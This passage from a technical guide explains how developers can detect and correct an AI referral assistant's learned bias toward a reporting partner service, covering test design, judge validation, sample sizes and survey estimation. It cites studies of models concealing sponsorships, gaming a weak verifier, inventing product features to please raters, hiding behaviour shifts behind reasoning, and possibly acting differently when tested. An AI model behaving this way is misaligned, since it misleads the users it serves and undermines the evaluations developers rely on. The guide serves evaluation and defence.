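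Each fact needs several wordings, such as "I can't afford a therapist" and "I'm two months behind on rent". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same social group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. An audit using a single cue could have found a bias of a different size, or even in the opposite direction.

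Testers can also easily change two things at once by accident. In *Curbside Chatbots*, the clinician's wording named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a condition, but the patient's wording named it in only seven. Differences between the answers to clinicians and patients therefore partly reflect whether the wording named the diagnosis.

The sixteen cases are all versions of one woman, so the test also needs other people, problems and places. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of AI agents that help people find social services, shows one way to create them. Its researchers collected 3,971 real services in Indiana and built simulated users whose constraints matched particular services. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), a study of an assistant for behavioural health organisations, shows how much practical detail a case can include. One of its examples is a 60-year-old man in a temporary shelter who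 is recovering from alcohol use disorder and fears that his past will stop him finding permanent housing.

The test should include some cases that need no referral. *Curbside Chatbots* included one person under ordinary stress and another who had lost a spouse three weeks earlier. When asked an open question, models suggested an average of 1.6 interventions for the stressed person and 5.0 for the bereaved one, compared with 11.8 across all cases. If referral training makes an assistant send people like these to a telehealth company, the assistant has learned to over-refer. The developer should count these cases separately, because destination shares cover only the referrals an assistant makes.

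The wording of the final question in each case also affects what the assistant recommends. Models recommended the meditation app Headspace to the stressed person in 84% of responses when asked about apps, but in only 6.5% when asked what they would recommend in general. A test that asks "Which service should I book?" will therefore favour bookable services, so most cases should end with something like "What should I do?"

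### Agreeing on acceptable destinations first

Before anyone runs the models, a few clinicians and community workers should independently mark each destination, and the option of no referral, as suitable or unsuitable for each case. If they read the assistant's answers first, a fluent argument for the telehealth company could persuade them. They also shouldn't know which destinations are partners.

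Without these lists, the test can detect a shift but can't show whether it hurts anyone. Moving insured users from one good therapist to another may be harmless, but moving uninsured users from a free clinic to a service they can't afford probably isn't. The lists also reveal bias that existed before referral training, which comparing the two versions would miss.

*Curbside Chatbots* omits an answer key because mental health experts often disagree about treatment. Disagreement is less of a problem when testing referrals, since several destinations can be suitable for the same person. A developer can count a destination as suitable if at least half the panel accepts it, then check whether a stricter rule changes the result. Once the lists of suitable destinations are final, the developer should save a dated copy so that nobody can adjust them to fit the assistant's answers.

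### Checking that the scoring works

Someone has to read every answer and record which destination it mainly recommends, which others it mentions, and whether it gives their prices and waiting times. With hundreds of answers, most developers will use an AI judge.

*Curbside Chatbots* tested its judge against people. Pairs of human coders read 200 responses and marked, for each intervention, whether the response advised against it. The coders' agreement with each other was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.83. The judge found about 98% of the interventions, but the coding software highlighted the judge's list, which probably made its omissions harder to notice.

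The judge was less reliable on whether a response advised seeing a professional. Agreement between human coders was only 0.39 on this question, and they found such advice in 74% of responses, compared with the judge's 85%. The judge found it in 95% of responses to patients and caregivers and 66% of responses to clinicians. That gap is large, but the 95% figure depends on whether a sentence like "a doctor could help with this" counts as advice to see one.

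Even if the 95% figure were accurate, it couldn't be used to detect referral bias, because "See a therapist" counts the same whether the therapist works at a free clinic or for a partner. An assistant could move all its referrals to the partner without changing the figure. The audit also didn't vary users' income, continue any conversation past the first answer or follow what real people did. The researchers queried the models without the system prompts, memory and web search that consumer products often add. A developer should test the assistant with whichever of these it will have when people use it.

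Software faults can distort results far more than disagreement between coders. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt the sponsored-flight experiments, they found three faults that produced no error message:

- They had allowed the judge only 64 tokens (word fragments) for each verdict. One judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned a blank, which the program recorded as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%.
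- Some models returned their answers in a different data field from the one the program read. The program stored blanks, and the judge never saw the answers.
- The judge also read the models' private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared, and concluded that the models had told users about the sponsorship. The concealment rate came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

The first fault would be especially serious in a referral test because it would make an assistant that favours its partner appear almost unbiased. Counting blank and "unclear" results separately would reveal the fault. The developer can also add a few dozen answers whose destination is obvious and check that the judge labels them correctly.

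Even with these faults fixed, the choice of judge affected the results. For the same 1,000 replies, three judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. The same judge should therefore score both versions of the assistant, without labels showing which version wrote each answer.

Errors can also enter after scoring. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gave fixed recommendations for how often to repeat a prompt when testing which brands a model recommends. The paper's second version withdraws them because a step in the analysis had replaced the real data with synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product using the method, but also published a full account of the error.

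### Comparing the model before and after training

After checking the scoring, the developer runs both versions on every case with the same system prompt, tools and settings. Running the old version twice shows how much the shares vary by chance. Kaplan (2026) did this for tests of self-interested behaviour in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and found that two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. If the referral test were equally noisy, a 2-point rise in the partner's share could easily be due to chance.

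A real rise might still have nothing to do with rewarding confirmations. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, followed three openly documented models through training. The stage that taught them which answers people prefer moved their choice of brand by 11 to 24 points, even though its data contained almost no brands. Referral training usually includes other rewards, for tone or safety, and these could also change where the assistant sends people.

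A control version can separate these causes. The developer trains another copy of the assistant on the same conversations for the same time, with every reward except the one for confirmed contact. If the partner's share rises by 10 points in the real version and by 8 in the control, most of the rise came from something other than that reward.

Kaplan also found that reasoning before answering can hide a shift in a model's behavior. Kaplan trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful, and another copy only on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, they scored almost the same on avoiding self-interested choices. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice scored 30 points lower. Nobody has shown that referral preferences behave this way, but testing in both modes takes little extra effort,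 and a developer may later shorten the reasoning to save money, which could expose a hidden bias.

The comparison can miss other things. Two versions might name the partner equally often while the newer one describes the free clinic less warmly, so the judge should also record prices and waiting times. A one-message case can't show an assistant wearing down a user's doubts over twenty minutes. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Mixing in real messages from users who have agreed to this makes the test harder to detect.

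### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the partner received 25% of referrals before training, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a general formula for comparing two groups. For shares, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of independent conversations for each model, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a test of two identical models would report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The variances are 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, which add up to 0.415. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.10² gives about 326 conversations per model. (A slightly different formula in *Statistical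 primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 329.)

With 80% power, the test misses a real 10-point rise one time in five. Reducing the miss rate to one in ten takes about 440 conversations per model. Detecting a rise from 25% to only 30% with 80% power takes about 1,250 per model.

The 326 conversations have to be independent, so in practice each one needs a different case. Running 33 cases ten times each would also produce 330 answers, but most of the repeats would add little information. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026), seven models each answered the same questions five times, and an average of 73% to 99% of the answers to a question were the same, depending on the model. If a model always sends the woman without insurance to telehealth, repeating her case nine more times doesn't show where it sends anyone else.

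Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the answers to the same case are. With ten runs and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 330 answers give as much information as 60 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI programming tools, ran each task 13 times and calculated design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, 13 runs give hardly more information than one. The 16 versions of one woman also resemble each other, so the analysis should treat them as a group.

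Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number needed. McNemar's test uses only the cases where the two models disagree. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes the test in a free software package for comparing models. If training moves 15% of cases to the partner and 5% away from it, the net rise is again 10 points, but about 155 cases are enough. Since nobody knows beforehand how many cases will switch, planning for 326 is safer.

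The overall share can hide the people most affected, as in this invented result from 400 cases, with 100 in each group.

| Type of user | Does the panel accept the partner? | Partner share before | Partner share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can wait | Rarely | 15% | 35% |
| Uninsured, urgent | Sometimes | 25% | 40% |
| Insured, can wait | Usually | 25% | 30% |
| Insured, urgent | Usually | 35% | 35% |
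| All users | | 25% | 35% |

Half of the overall rise comes from uninsured people who could have waited for the free clinic. A group of 100 is large enough to detect their 20-point rise, but detecting the 15-point rise among urgent uninsured users would take about 150. The developer should also choose the most important comparison in advance, because anyone who checks twenty groups at the 5% level can expect one to show a difference by chance.

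The test cases represent only the kinds of people and places the developer thought to include, however many cases there are. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. Three hundred cases from large cities are weak evidence of how the assistant will behave in a county with one clinic.

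### Swapping the reporting link

The swap test checks whether the assistant's recommendations depend on which service reports completed visits to the developer. The developer gives the assistant a directory with two invented services, Alder and Birch, that have the same price, waiting time, licence and distance from the user. Users can book either one in the chat, because easier booking would be a good reason to recommend one over the other. The directory lists only one service as reporting completed visits, which is Alder in half the conversations and Birch in the other half.

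If the link has no effect, the linked service should receive 50% of referrals on average. Suppose Alder receives 80% when it has the link and 60% when Birch has it. Birch then receives 40% with the link, so the linked service's average share is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%. The assistant is biased towards Alder's name and also towards whichever service reports back.

Gillani and Baig asked models to choose among five invented doctors and randomly varied each doctor's name, price, rating and other features. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 cut a doctor's chance of selection by 20 percentage points, and moving from first to last on the list cut it by 6. Names had an effect even among doctors of the same apparent gender and ethnicity. The developer therefore has to randomise the order as well as the link, and use many pairs of names.

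Asking the assistant to explain its choice can't replace this test. The doctors' apparent gender and ethnicity affected the models' choices, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons the models gave.

The swap test can easily miss the bias. During training, the assistant may never see any text about which services report back. If recommending certain companies earned more reward, it may learn to favor those companies by name and ignore whether a company reports back. It would then split its referrals evenly between Alder and Birch in the test but still send real users to the partner.

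To check for this, the developer can repeat the test with the partner's real name and a directory stating that its link has moved to a competitor. If the trained version still chooses the partner more often than the old version does, it has probably learned the name. The developer needs the old version as a baseline because it may already favor well-known names. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that well-known brands almost completely dominated recommendations when products were otherwise identical, but lost that dominance once the products differed in quality.

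The assistant may instead have learned to prefer a type of service. To test for this, evaluators could offer it an invented telehealth company and an invented free clinic, both suitable for the user, and check whether the trained version chooses telehealth more often than the old version.

A more expensive test changes which company reports contacts during training. The developer trains two copies of the assistant on simulated users who behave identically. Only company A reports contacts to the first copy's training system, and only company B reports to the second's. If each copy comes to favour the company that reported to it, the reporting link caused the preference, whether the assistant learned the company's name or something else. Simulated users may not act like real ones, so this test is better for identifying the cause of the bias than for measuring its size.

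### Warning signs after release

Live data covers people and problems that nobody thought to include in the test. The patterns below deserve investigation, though each could also have a cause other than the bias.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed contacts rise, but users report no more help | A destination has started reporting visits that were already happening | Check whether referral shares changed, and recount using only destinations that reported throughout |
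| The assistant offers paid services to people who say they can't afford them | No free service nearby could see them in time, or the paid one has a low-cost option | Look up what was available that day, and check whether the assistant mentioned the price |
| The assistant ignores a relative the user mentioned | The relative is unsafe or unavailable, or the user has already spoken to them | Ask reviewers to read the whole conversation and judge whether the relative was a reasonable suggestion |

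Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 referrals a month and confirmed contacts rise by 400. If referral shares stayed the same and all 400 came from a hospital that opened a data link that month, only the reporting has improved. But if the partner's share rose from 25% to 39%, that alone would produce about 400 more confirmations at the rates in the four-destination example (1,400 × 0.285 = 399). User reports have to come from a follow-up sample, because people who volunteer feedback may not be typical.

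For the other two signs, the developer can take conversations from consenting users, cut them off just before the referral and have both versions of the assistant write the next reply. If no free clinic had space, the old version should suggest the paid service about as often as the new one. The same comparison works for relatives, as long as the reviewers don't know which version wrote which reply.

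A developer can get further evidence by changing one detail in the user's message. If the message says that she used to call her sister every Sunday, a good assistant might ask whether they still talk. If the developer changes it to say that her sister takes her money, the assistant should become less likely to suggest calling her. An assistant that ignores the sister in both versions isn't leaving her out to protect the user.

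## Estimating the contacts that nobody reports

Comparing an assistant before and after training can reveal a bias, but to correct the reward, a developer has to estimate how many users reach each destination, including destinations that report nothing. The simplest methods use only the confirmations the developer already has, while the stronger ones involve asking users what happened.

### Recording silence as unknown

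The easiest fix is to store three outcomes instead of two: confirmed, known to have failed, and unknown. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) reviews methods for data in which only some of the successes are labeled and nothing else is. One of its examples is a medical record, which lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient whose record doesn't mention diabetes may still have it, because diabetes often goes undiagnosed. Similarly, an unconfirmed referral may have led to a contact that nobody reported.

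Keeping the unknowns separate gives a valid range for the contact rate, but often a very wide one. If a free clinic confirms 400 of 10,000 referrals and reports nothing else, its contact rate could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. If the telehealth partner confirms visits for 28.5% of referrals and also reports missed appointments, leaving only 5% of outcomes unknown, its contact rate must be between 28.5% and 33.5%. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which service has the higher contact rate.

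### Dividing by the confirmation rate

If the developer knows that the clinic reports one visit in ten, each confirmation stands for ten visits and can earn 10 points. In general, a confirmed contact earns 1/q and everything else earns 0. The average reward is then s × q × 1/q = s, so differences in reporting no longer affect it. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a more general version for programs that check mathematical answers. Such programs can reject a correct answer because of its format. If R is the program's score (0 or 1), the corrected reward is

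(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Here ρ₀ is the share of wrong answers that the program accepts and ρ₁ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The share of correct answers it accepts, 1 − ρ₁, is equivalent to q. If the program never accepts a wrong answer, ρ₀ is 0 and the formula becomes R/q.

In one test, the researchers made a checker reject 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, while accepting 20% of wrong answers. Before training, a small model got 20.3% of questions right across six mathematics tests. Training on the checker's uncorrected scores reduced this to 17.6%, while training on corrected scores raised it to 31.2%. Uneven errors can therefore leave a model worse than it was before training, and a fairly simple correction can remove much of their effect.

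The main drawback of correcting referral scores is noise. The corrected score is 1/q with probability s × q and 0 otherwise, so its variance (a measure of how widely scores scatter around their average) is s/q − s². This is 0.40/0.10 − 0.40² = 3.84 for the clinic and 0.30/0.95 − 0.30² = 0.23 for the partner. To estimate each contact rate to within 5 percentage points, the developer would need about 5,900 clinic referrals and about 350 partner referrals.

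The next table applies the correction to the four-destination example, again with equal starting shares and β at 0.1.

| Destination | q | Points per confirmation | Variance | Share after training, uncorrected | Share after training, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner service | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 83% | 18% |
| Free clinic | 0.10 | 10 | 3.84 | 7% | 50% |
| Peer group | 0.02 | 50 | 17.38 | 5% | 30% |
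| Family | 0 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated | 5% | 1% |

The correction fails completely for family. No family contact is ever confirmed, so there is no confirmation to give extra weight, and the developer can't divide by zero. Family referrals still score 0 while the clinic's and the peer group's scores rise, so family ends up with an even smaller share of referrals than before. Average benefit improves from 0.166 to 0.224, barely above its pre-training value of 0.219. If the reward also reflected how often users actually reach their relatives, average benefit would be 0.260.

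A wrong value of q can also cause large errors in the estimate. If the clinic really reports 10% of visits but the developer believes it reports 20%, the clinic's estimated contact rate falls from 40% to 20%, below the partner's. The reporting rate can also vary between users of one clinic. If only patients who are comfortable with paperwork sign the consent form, multiplying their visits by ten makes the clinic look better than it is for people like them and worse than it is for everyone else.

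Some training algorithms cancel the weights. GRPO, a widely used one, generates a group of replies to the same message and rescales their scores using the group's average and spread. If one of eight replies earns a confirmation and the others score 0, the successful reply's rescaled score is 2.65, whether the confirmation was worth 1 point or 10. Cai and colleagues avoid a similar problem by passing their corrections to the algorithm without this rescaling.

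The same paper also describes a second correction, which avoids the division and was more stable when errors were common. Applied to referrals, it gives a confirmed contact 1 − q points and an unconfirmed referral −q points. This works for mathematics if one error rate applies to every answer. But if q differs between destinations, the average score is −q(1 − s), which is −0.67 for the partner, −0.06 for the clinic and 0 for family. A developer who copied this method would create a bias towards destinations that don't report.

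### Asking a random sample of users

The developer follows up with a random sample of users and asks them what happened. Their answers can cover every destination, because users can report a call to a sister as easily as a telehealth appointment.

Suppose the assistant has referred 10,000 people to the free clinic, which has confirmed 400 visits. The naive contact rate is 4%. The developer then asks 500 randomly chosen users whether they went. Of these, 300 reply and 120 say yes, which gives a contact rate of 120/300, or 40%. If that is right, about 4,000 people went, and the clinic's confirmation rate, which is the q needed for weighting, is 400/4,000, or 10%.

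The other 200 people may differ from those who replied. The table shows how much they could change the result.

| Assumption about the 200 who didn't reply | Estimated contact rate |
|---|---|
| None of them went | 120/500 = 24% |
| They went as often as those who replied | 40% |
| All of them went | 320/500 = 64% |

The survey makes it likely that more people reach the clinic than the partner, but doesn't prove it, because the partner's 30% contact rate falls inside this range. The clinic's rate is higher if more than 15% of the non-responders went, and 40% of those who replied said they did. The naive 4% is far too low, unless at least five in six of the people who said yes were wrong or lying.

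The developer cares about benefit as well as contact. With the earlier values of v (0.70 for the clinic and 0.50 for the partner), the average benefit of a clinic referral is 0.168 even if only 24% of users go, compared with 0.150 for the partner. Chance variation in a sample of 500 could lower the 24% to about 20%, which would make the two benefits roughly equal.

A second, more persistent round can narrow the range. Suppose the developer picks 50 of the 200 non-responders at random, phones them several times and pays them for their time. If 40 answer and 8 of them went, then between 8 and 18 of the 50 went. Applying those shares to all 200 gives an overall contact rate of 30% to 38%. Fifty is a small sample, but calling them does more to settle the comparison than sending the original message to thousands more users.

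Health researchers have used this method on a much larger scale. Sikazwe, Eshun-Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Retention and viral suppression in a cohort of HIV patients*, studied 32 HIV clinics in Zambia. Of the clinics' 104,966 patients, 17,602 were at least 90 days late for an appointment and had no recorded death or transfer. The researchers chose 2,892 of those 17,602 at random. Health workers who knew the area searched paper files, made phone calls and visited homes, and found new information on 2,163 of the patients chosen (75%).

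Many of the "lost" patients were still receiving treatment, 836 at their original clinic and 457 at another. Weighting these results to represent all patients raised the estimated share still in care after two years from 72.3% to 91.2%. Among patients who had recently started treatment, it rose from 42.7% to 77.3%. But treating every unknown outcome as a success would also have been wrong, because the clinics' records had missed deaths. The estimated share of all patients who had died rose from 1.2% to 4.9%.

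An AI developer can't send someone to each user's home, and follow-up after referrals often goes unanswered. *Improving community participation in clinical and translational research* studied community health workers who referred people to medical and social services. In that study, 61.6% of participants took part in the 30-day follow-up, but the rate ranged from 39% to 75.7% between sites. If response rates differ as much between destinations, comparing only the people who reply could rank the destinations incorrectly.

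*Identifying at-risk individuals for diseases of despair* (Calo, Bufalini and colleagues, 2024) had far fewer replies. It studied callers to a Pennsylvania helpline who accepted referrals for suicidal thoughts, alcohol or drug use, or flu vaccination. Only 35 of the 265 callers completed the 30-day survey, and 22 of them reported acting on a referral. The share of all callers who did so could be anywhere from 8% to 95%, depending on what the other 230 did. The survey also counted searching for more information as acting on a referral, so it doesn't show how many people reached a service.

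Developers can't avoid these problems by borrowing a contact rate from published research. The systematic review *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* found reported rates from 3% to 75%, depending heavily on the setting.

### Combining predictions with the sample

The developer usually knows something about the people who didn't reply. Suppose half of the 500 users in the clinic survey had said they owned a car and the other half had said they didn't.

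| | Asked | Replied | Went | Contact rate among those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a car | 250 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| No car | 250 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 120 | 40% |

Car owners were more likely both to visit the clinic and to reply, so the 40% estimate is probably too high. Weighting car owners and non-owners equally, to match their shares of all referrals, lowers it to 35%.

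With dozens of facts about each user, the developer can train a model to predict who went and use the survey to correct it. The doubly robust estimate does this:

ŝ = (1/n) Σ [ m(xᵢ) + (aᵢ / pᵢ) × (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) ]

The sum covers all n referrals to a destination. For user i, xᵢ is what the developer knows about them, and m(xᵢ) is the predicted chance that they made contact. If the developer asked and the user replied, aᵢ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The chance that the developer asks and the user replies is pᵢ, and yᵢ is the user's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

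Suppose the model predicts that 60% of car owners and 40% of other users went, for an average of 50%. According to the survey, these predictions are too high by 10 and 20 points respectively. Since the groups are the same size, the formula subtracts 15 points and gives 35%. It weights each reply by the number of users it represents. The developer asked 5% of users, and 80% of the car owners asked replied, so pᵢ is 4% for car owners and each of their replies represents 25 people. For people without a car, pᵢ is 2% and each reply represents 50.

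The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate (*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, 2011). If the developer wrongly assumed that both groups were equally likely to reply but had accurate predictions, the estimate would still be 35%. If the predictions were wrong too, it would be 36.7%. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) traces the method to statistical work on incomplete data from the 1970s.

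The method also requires that every kind of user have some chance of being asked and replying, so a developer who never surveys people referred to relatives learns nothing about them. Within each group, those who reply must be similar to those who don't. If people who went to the clinic are more willing to answer *because* they went, knowing who owns a car won't remove the bias, and the developer has to rely on the wider range or on a second round of calls.

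A developer can use these estimates in training by giving every clinic referral for a given type of user the same reward, the estimated contact rate for that type. This reward is stable, but it gives the assistant no credit for explaining a first appointment well. Scoring each conversation with the expression in square brackets would keep the incentive to explain well, but the rewards would be much noisier.

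### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A follow-up sample finds contacts that the reporting system missed. A reward system can also make the opposite error by counting failures as successes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, where a "verifier" is the program that checks a model's answers.

In the main language-model experiment, a small model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

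The researchers also prove that nobody can reliably detect this from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. They propose auditing some accepted answers and using the errors to adjust training. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final model's answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

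These results are encouraging for anyone who can make only a few checks. But Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If a clinic reports only 10% of its visits, nine in ten referrals that led to a visit go unconfirmed, which is equivalent to rejecting correct answers. Their audits cover accepted answers, but finding unreported visits requires checking referrals that nobody confirmed. A developer may need both kinds of check, since partners can also report bookings as visits.

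The paper's appendix explains why auditing confirmations isn't enough. In referral terms,

actual contacts = confirmations − false confirmations + unreported contacts

In the four-destination example, training on the uncorrected reward increased confirmations from 8% to 24% of referrals, while unreported contacts fell from 33% to 8%. Every confirmation was genuine, so an audit of confirmations would have found nothing wrong, even though fewer people were getting help.

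### Judging advice after a simulated outcome

Another approach is to simulate outcomes rather than wait for real ones. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have evaluators judge an assistant's advice after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user follows it.

The main test used a shopping assistant. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase. Language models played the customers and gave the ratings used in training. The first version learned to please customers by making things up, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

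The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying something that didn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
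| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who relied on them would have missed a large difference in how well the two assistants served people.

For referrals, an evaluator might read a simulated outcome in which the woman without insurance called the clinic and got an appointment in five weeks, or one in which she could afford only one telehealth session. The same method can simulate a call to her sister, so suggesting family no longer scores zero just because nobody reports back.

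The main difficulty is making these stories accurate. In the shopping experiment, a table listed each product's features, so the simulation could check whether the television was suitable. There is no such table for whether the sister will answer the phone. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the assistant no incentive to mislead users, because the assistant's words don't affect the simulated facts. But if the simulation makes telehealth easier to use than it is, training will still favour telehealth. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex situations with several stages. Before using simulated contact rates in a reward, a developer should compare them with the rates from a follow-up sample.

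### Coached and mistaken answers

An assistant rewarded when users answer yes to a survey will learn to encourage that answer, so a separate system should send the question with fixed wording, and the assistant shouldn't know which users will receive it. The assistant could still influence users' answers in advance, for example by telling them that saying yes helps other people get care, so reviewers should search conversations for any mention of the survey.

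A good question is neutral and asks for details. Sikazwe and colleagues asked patients whether they had seen any health worker for HIV treatment since their last recorded visit, and those who said yes gave a date. A developer could similarly ask, "Since we last spoke, have you been in touch with anyone about this?" and then ask those who say yes whom they contacted and when.

Some people will give wrong answers even without coaching. The developer can measure this with partner referrals, since appointment records show who attended. Suppose 10% of the people who missed their telehealth appointments say they went, while everyone who attended says so. If clinic users misreport at the same rates, the formula from Cai and colleagues corrects the survey's 40% to (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 33%. The lower limit of 24% may also be too high, because it assumes that every yes is true.

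### Asking about family and other private contacts

A message asking whether a user called her sister may feel intrusive, and, as mentioned earlier, an abusive partner might read one about a shelter. Some people would avoid a service if they thought it might share information about them. In *Understanding the Profile and Needs of Abused Men*, a study of calls to a British domestic violence charity, 65.1% of callers said they wouldn't have called if the helpline hadn't been confidential.

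Developers can reduce the risk by asking only people who agreed to follow-up and by putting the question inside the app instead of in a notification. They should also contact only the user. The Zambian researchers sometimes got information from spouses and neighbours, but an AI company that phoned a woman's sister to ask about her depression would betray her trust.

Another survey method for sensitive questions is randomised response. Half the time, the app replaces the user's answer with a random yes or no before it leaves the phone. The developer can't tell whether any particular yes is true, but can still estimate the overall rate. If 40% of users really called a relative, about 45% of the answers will be yes, and the developer can recover the true rate by calculating (0.45 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.40. The developer needs about four times as many replies to get the same precision as it would with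 unaltered answers.

Even this may be too much for someone who has just left a violent partner. For such users, the developer should accept that some outcomes will stay unknown and score the referral differently, for example by asking clinicians to judge the advice.

### Whether the referral caused the contact

The woman in the example used to call her sister every Sunday, so she might have called again without any advice. A follow-up survey would count the call as a success for the assistant even if the advice made no difference.

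In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) show how misleading a simple follow-up question can be. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The 16-point gap is a better guide to how much the advice changed behaviour than the 75.6% alone, though it isn't an exact measure because the two groups received different kinds of advice.

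The developer can measure the effect of a referral by finding cases in which two destinations are equally suitable, choosing at random which one the assistant recommends, and asking every user about both. The table gives an invented result.

| Destination | Contact rate when recommended | Contact rate when not recommended | Contacts added by the referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
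| Free clinic | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

Family has the higher contact rate, but recommending the clinic leads to more contacts that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A reward based on added contacts would therefore favour the clinic for these users, while one based on total contacts would favour family.

Extra contacts don't necessarily leave people better off. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot had no greater long-term improvement in well-being than those who discussed hobbies, even though most said they had followed the advice. The study looked at general advice rather than referrals, and a visit to a doctor may well do more good than a tip from a chatbot.

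## Rewarding the choice of destination separately from the contact

Even accurate contact rates don't show which destination suits a given user, so a reward for contact alone could favour sending a man with psychosis to his brother. One way to avoid this is to split the reward in two. The first part scores the choice of destination when the assistant gives the advice. The second uses confirmations only to improve how the assistant words a referral it has already chosen.

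### Scoring how well a destination fits

Under a *fit-based reward*, assessors read the conversation and a description of the destination, then score how well the two match. The description lists the services on offer, the waiting time, the price to the user and the languages spoken. It omits the destination's name, whether it reports back and whether it pays the developer. The blinding can't be perfect, because assessors can still tell when the destination is a sister, and most would guess that a telehealth company is more likely than a library group to have a contract.

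A short scoring guide might look like this:

| Question | Full points | Half points | No points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 4: can help with the main problem | 2: can help with part of it | Can't help |
| Urgency | 2: available as soon as the user needs it | 1: later than ideal, but safe | Too late to be safe |
| Budget | 2: affordable for as long as the user needs it | 1: affordable with sacrifices | Unaffordable after a session or two |
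| Language | 1: uses a language the user speaks well | | Doesn't |
| Existing relationships | 1: builds on a relationship the user trusts | | Doesn't |

A destination that scores zero for need, urgency, budget or language can get a total of at most 3 out of 10, because a quick appointment is little use to someone who can't pay for it. A destination that could put the user in danger, such as a violent relative, scores zero overall. If the best choice depends on something the user hasn't said, a reply that asks about it scores as high as one that names the best destination.

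Suppose the woman without insurance speaks English and can afford only one video appointment. She hasn't said whether she and her sister still get on.

| Destination | Need | Urgency | Budget | Language | Relationships | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth company | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 (limited from 7) |
| Free clinic | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Peer group | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
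| Sister | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 (8 if she trusts her sister) |

Dividing by 10 puts these scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If the starting shares are equal and β is 0.1, an assistant trained on the scaled scores would send 57% of users like her to the clinic, 21% each to the peer group and family, and under 1% to the telehealth company. The average benefit would be 0.255, compared with 0.219 before training and 0.166 under the confirmed-contact reward.

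That result depends heavily on the assessors. If they overlooked her lost insurance and gave the telehealth company full points for budget, its fit would be 9. It would then receive 61% of referrals, and average benefit would fall to 0.191.

### How experts write and weight criteria

The guide above uses the same questions for everyone. Writing new criteria for each conversation takes more work, but OpenAI did this for the test described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the test. Most earlier tests had focused on emergencies.

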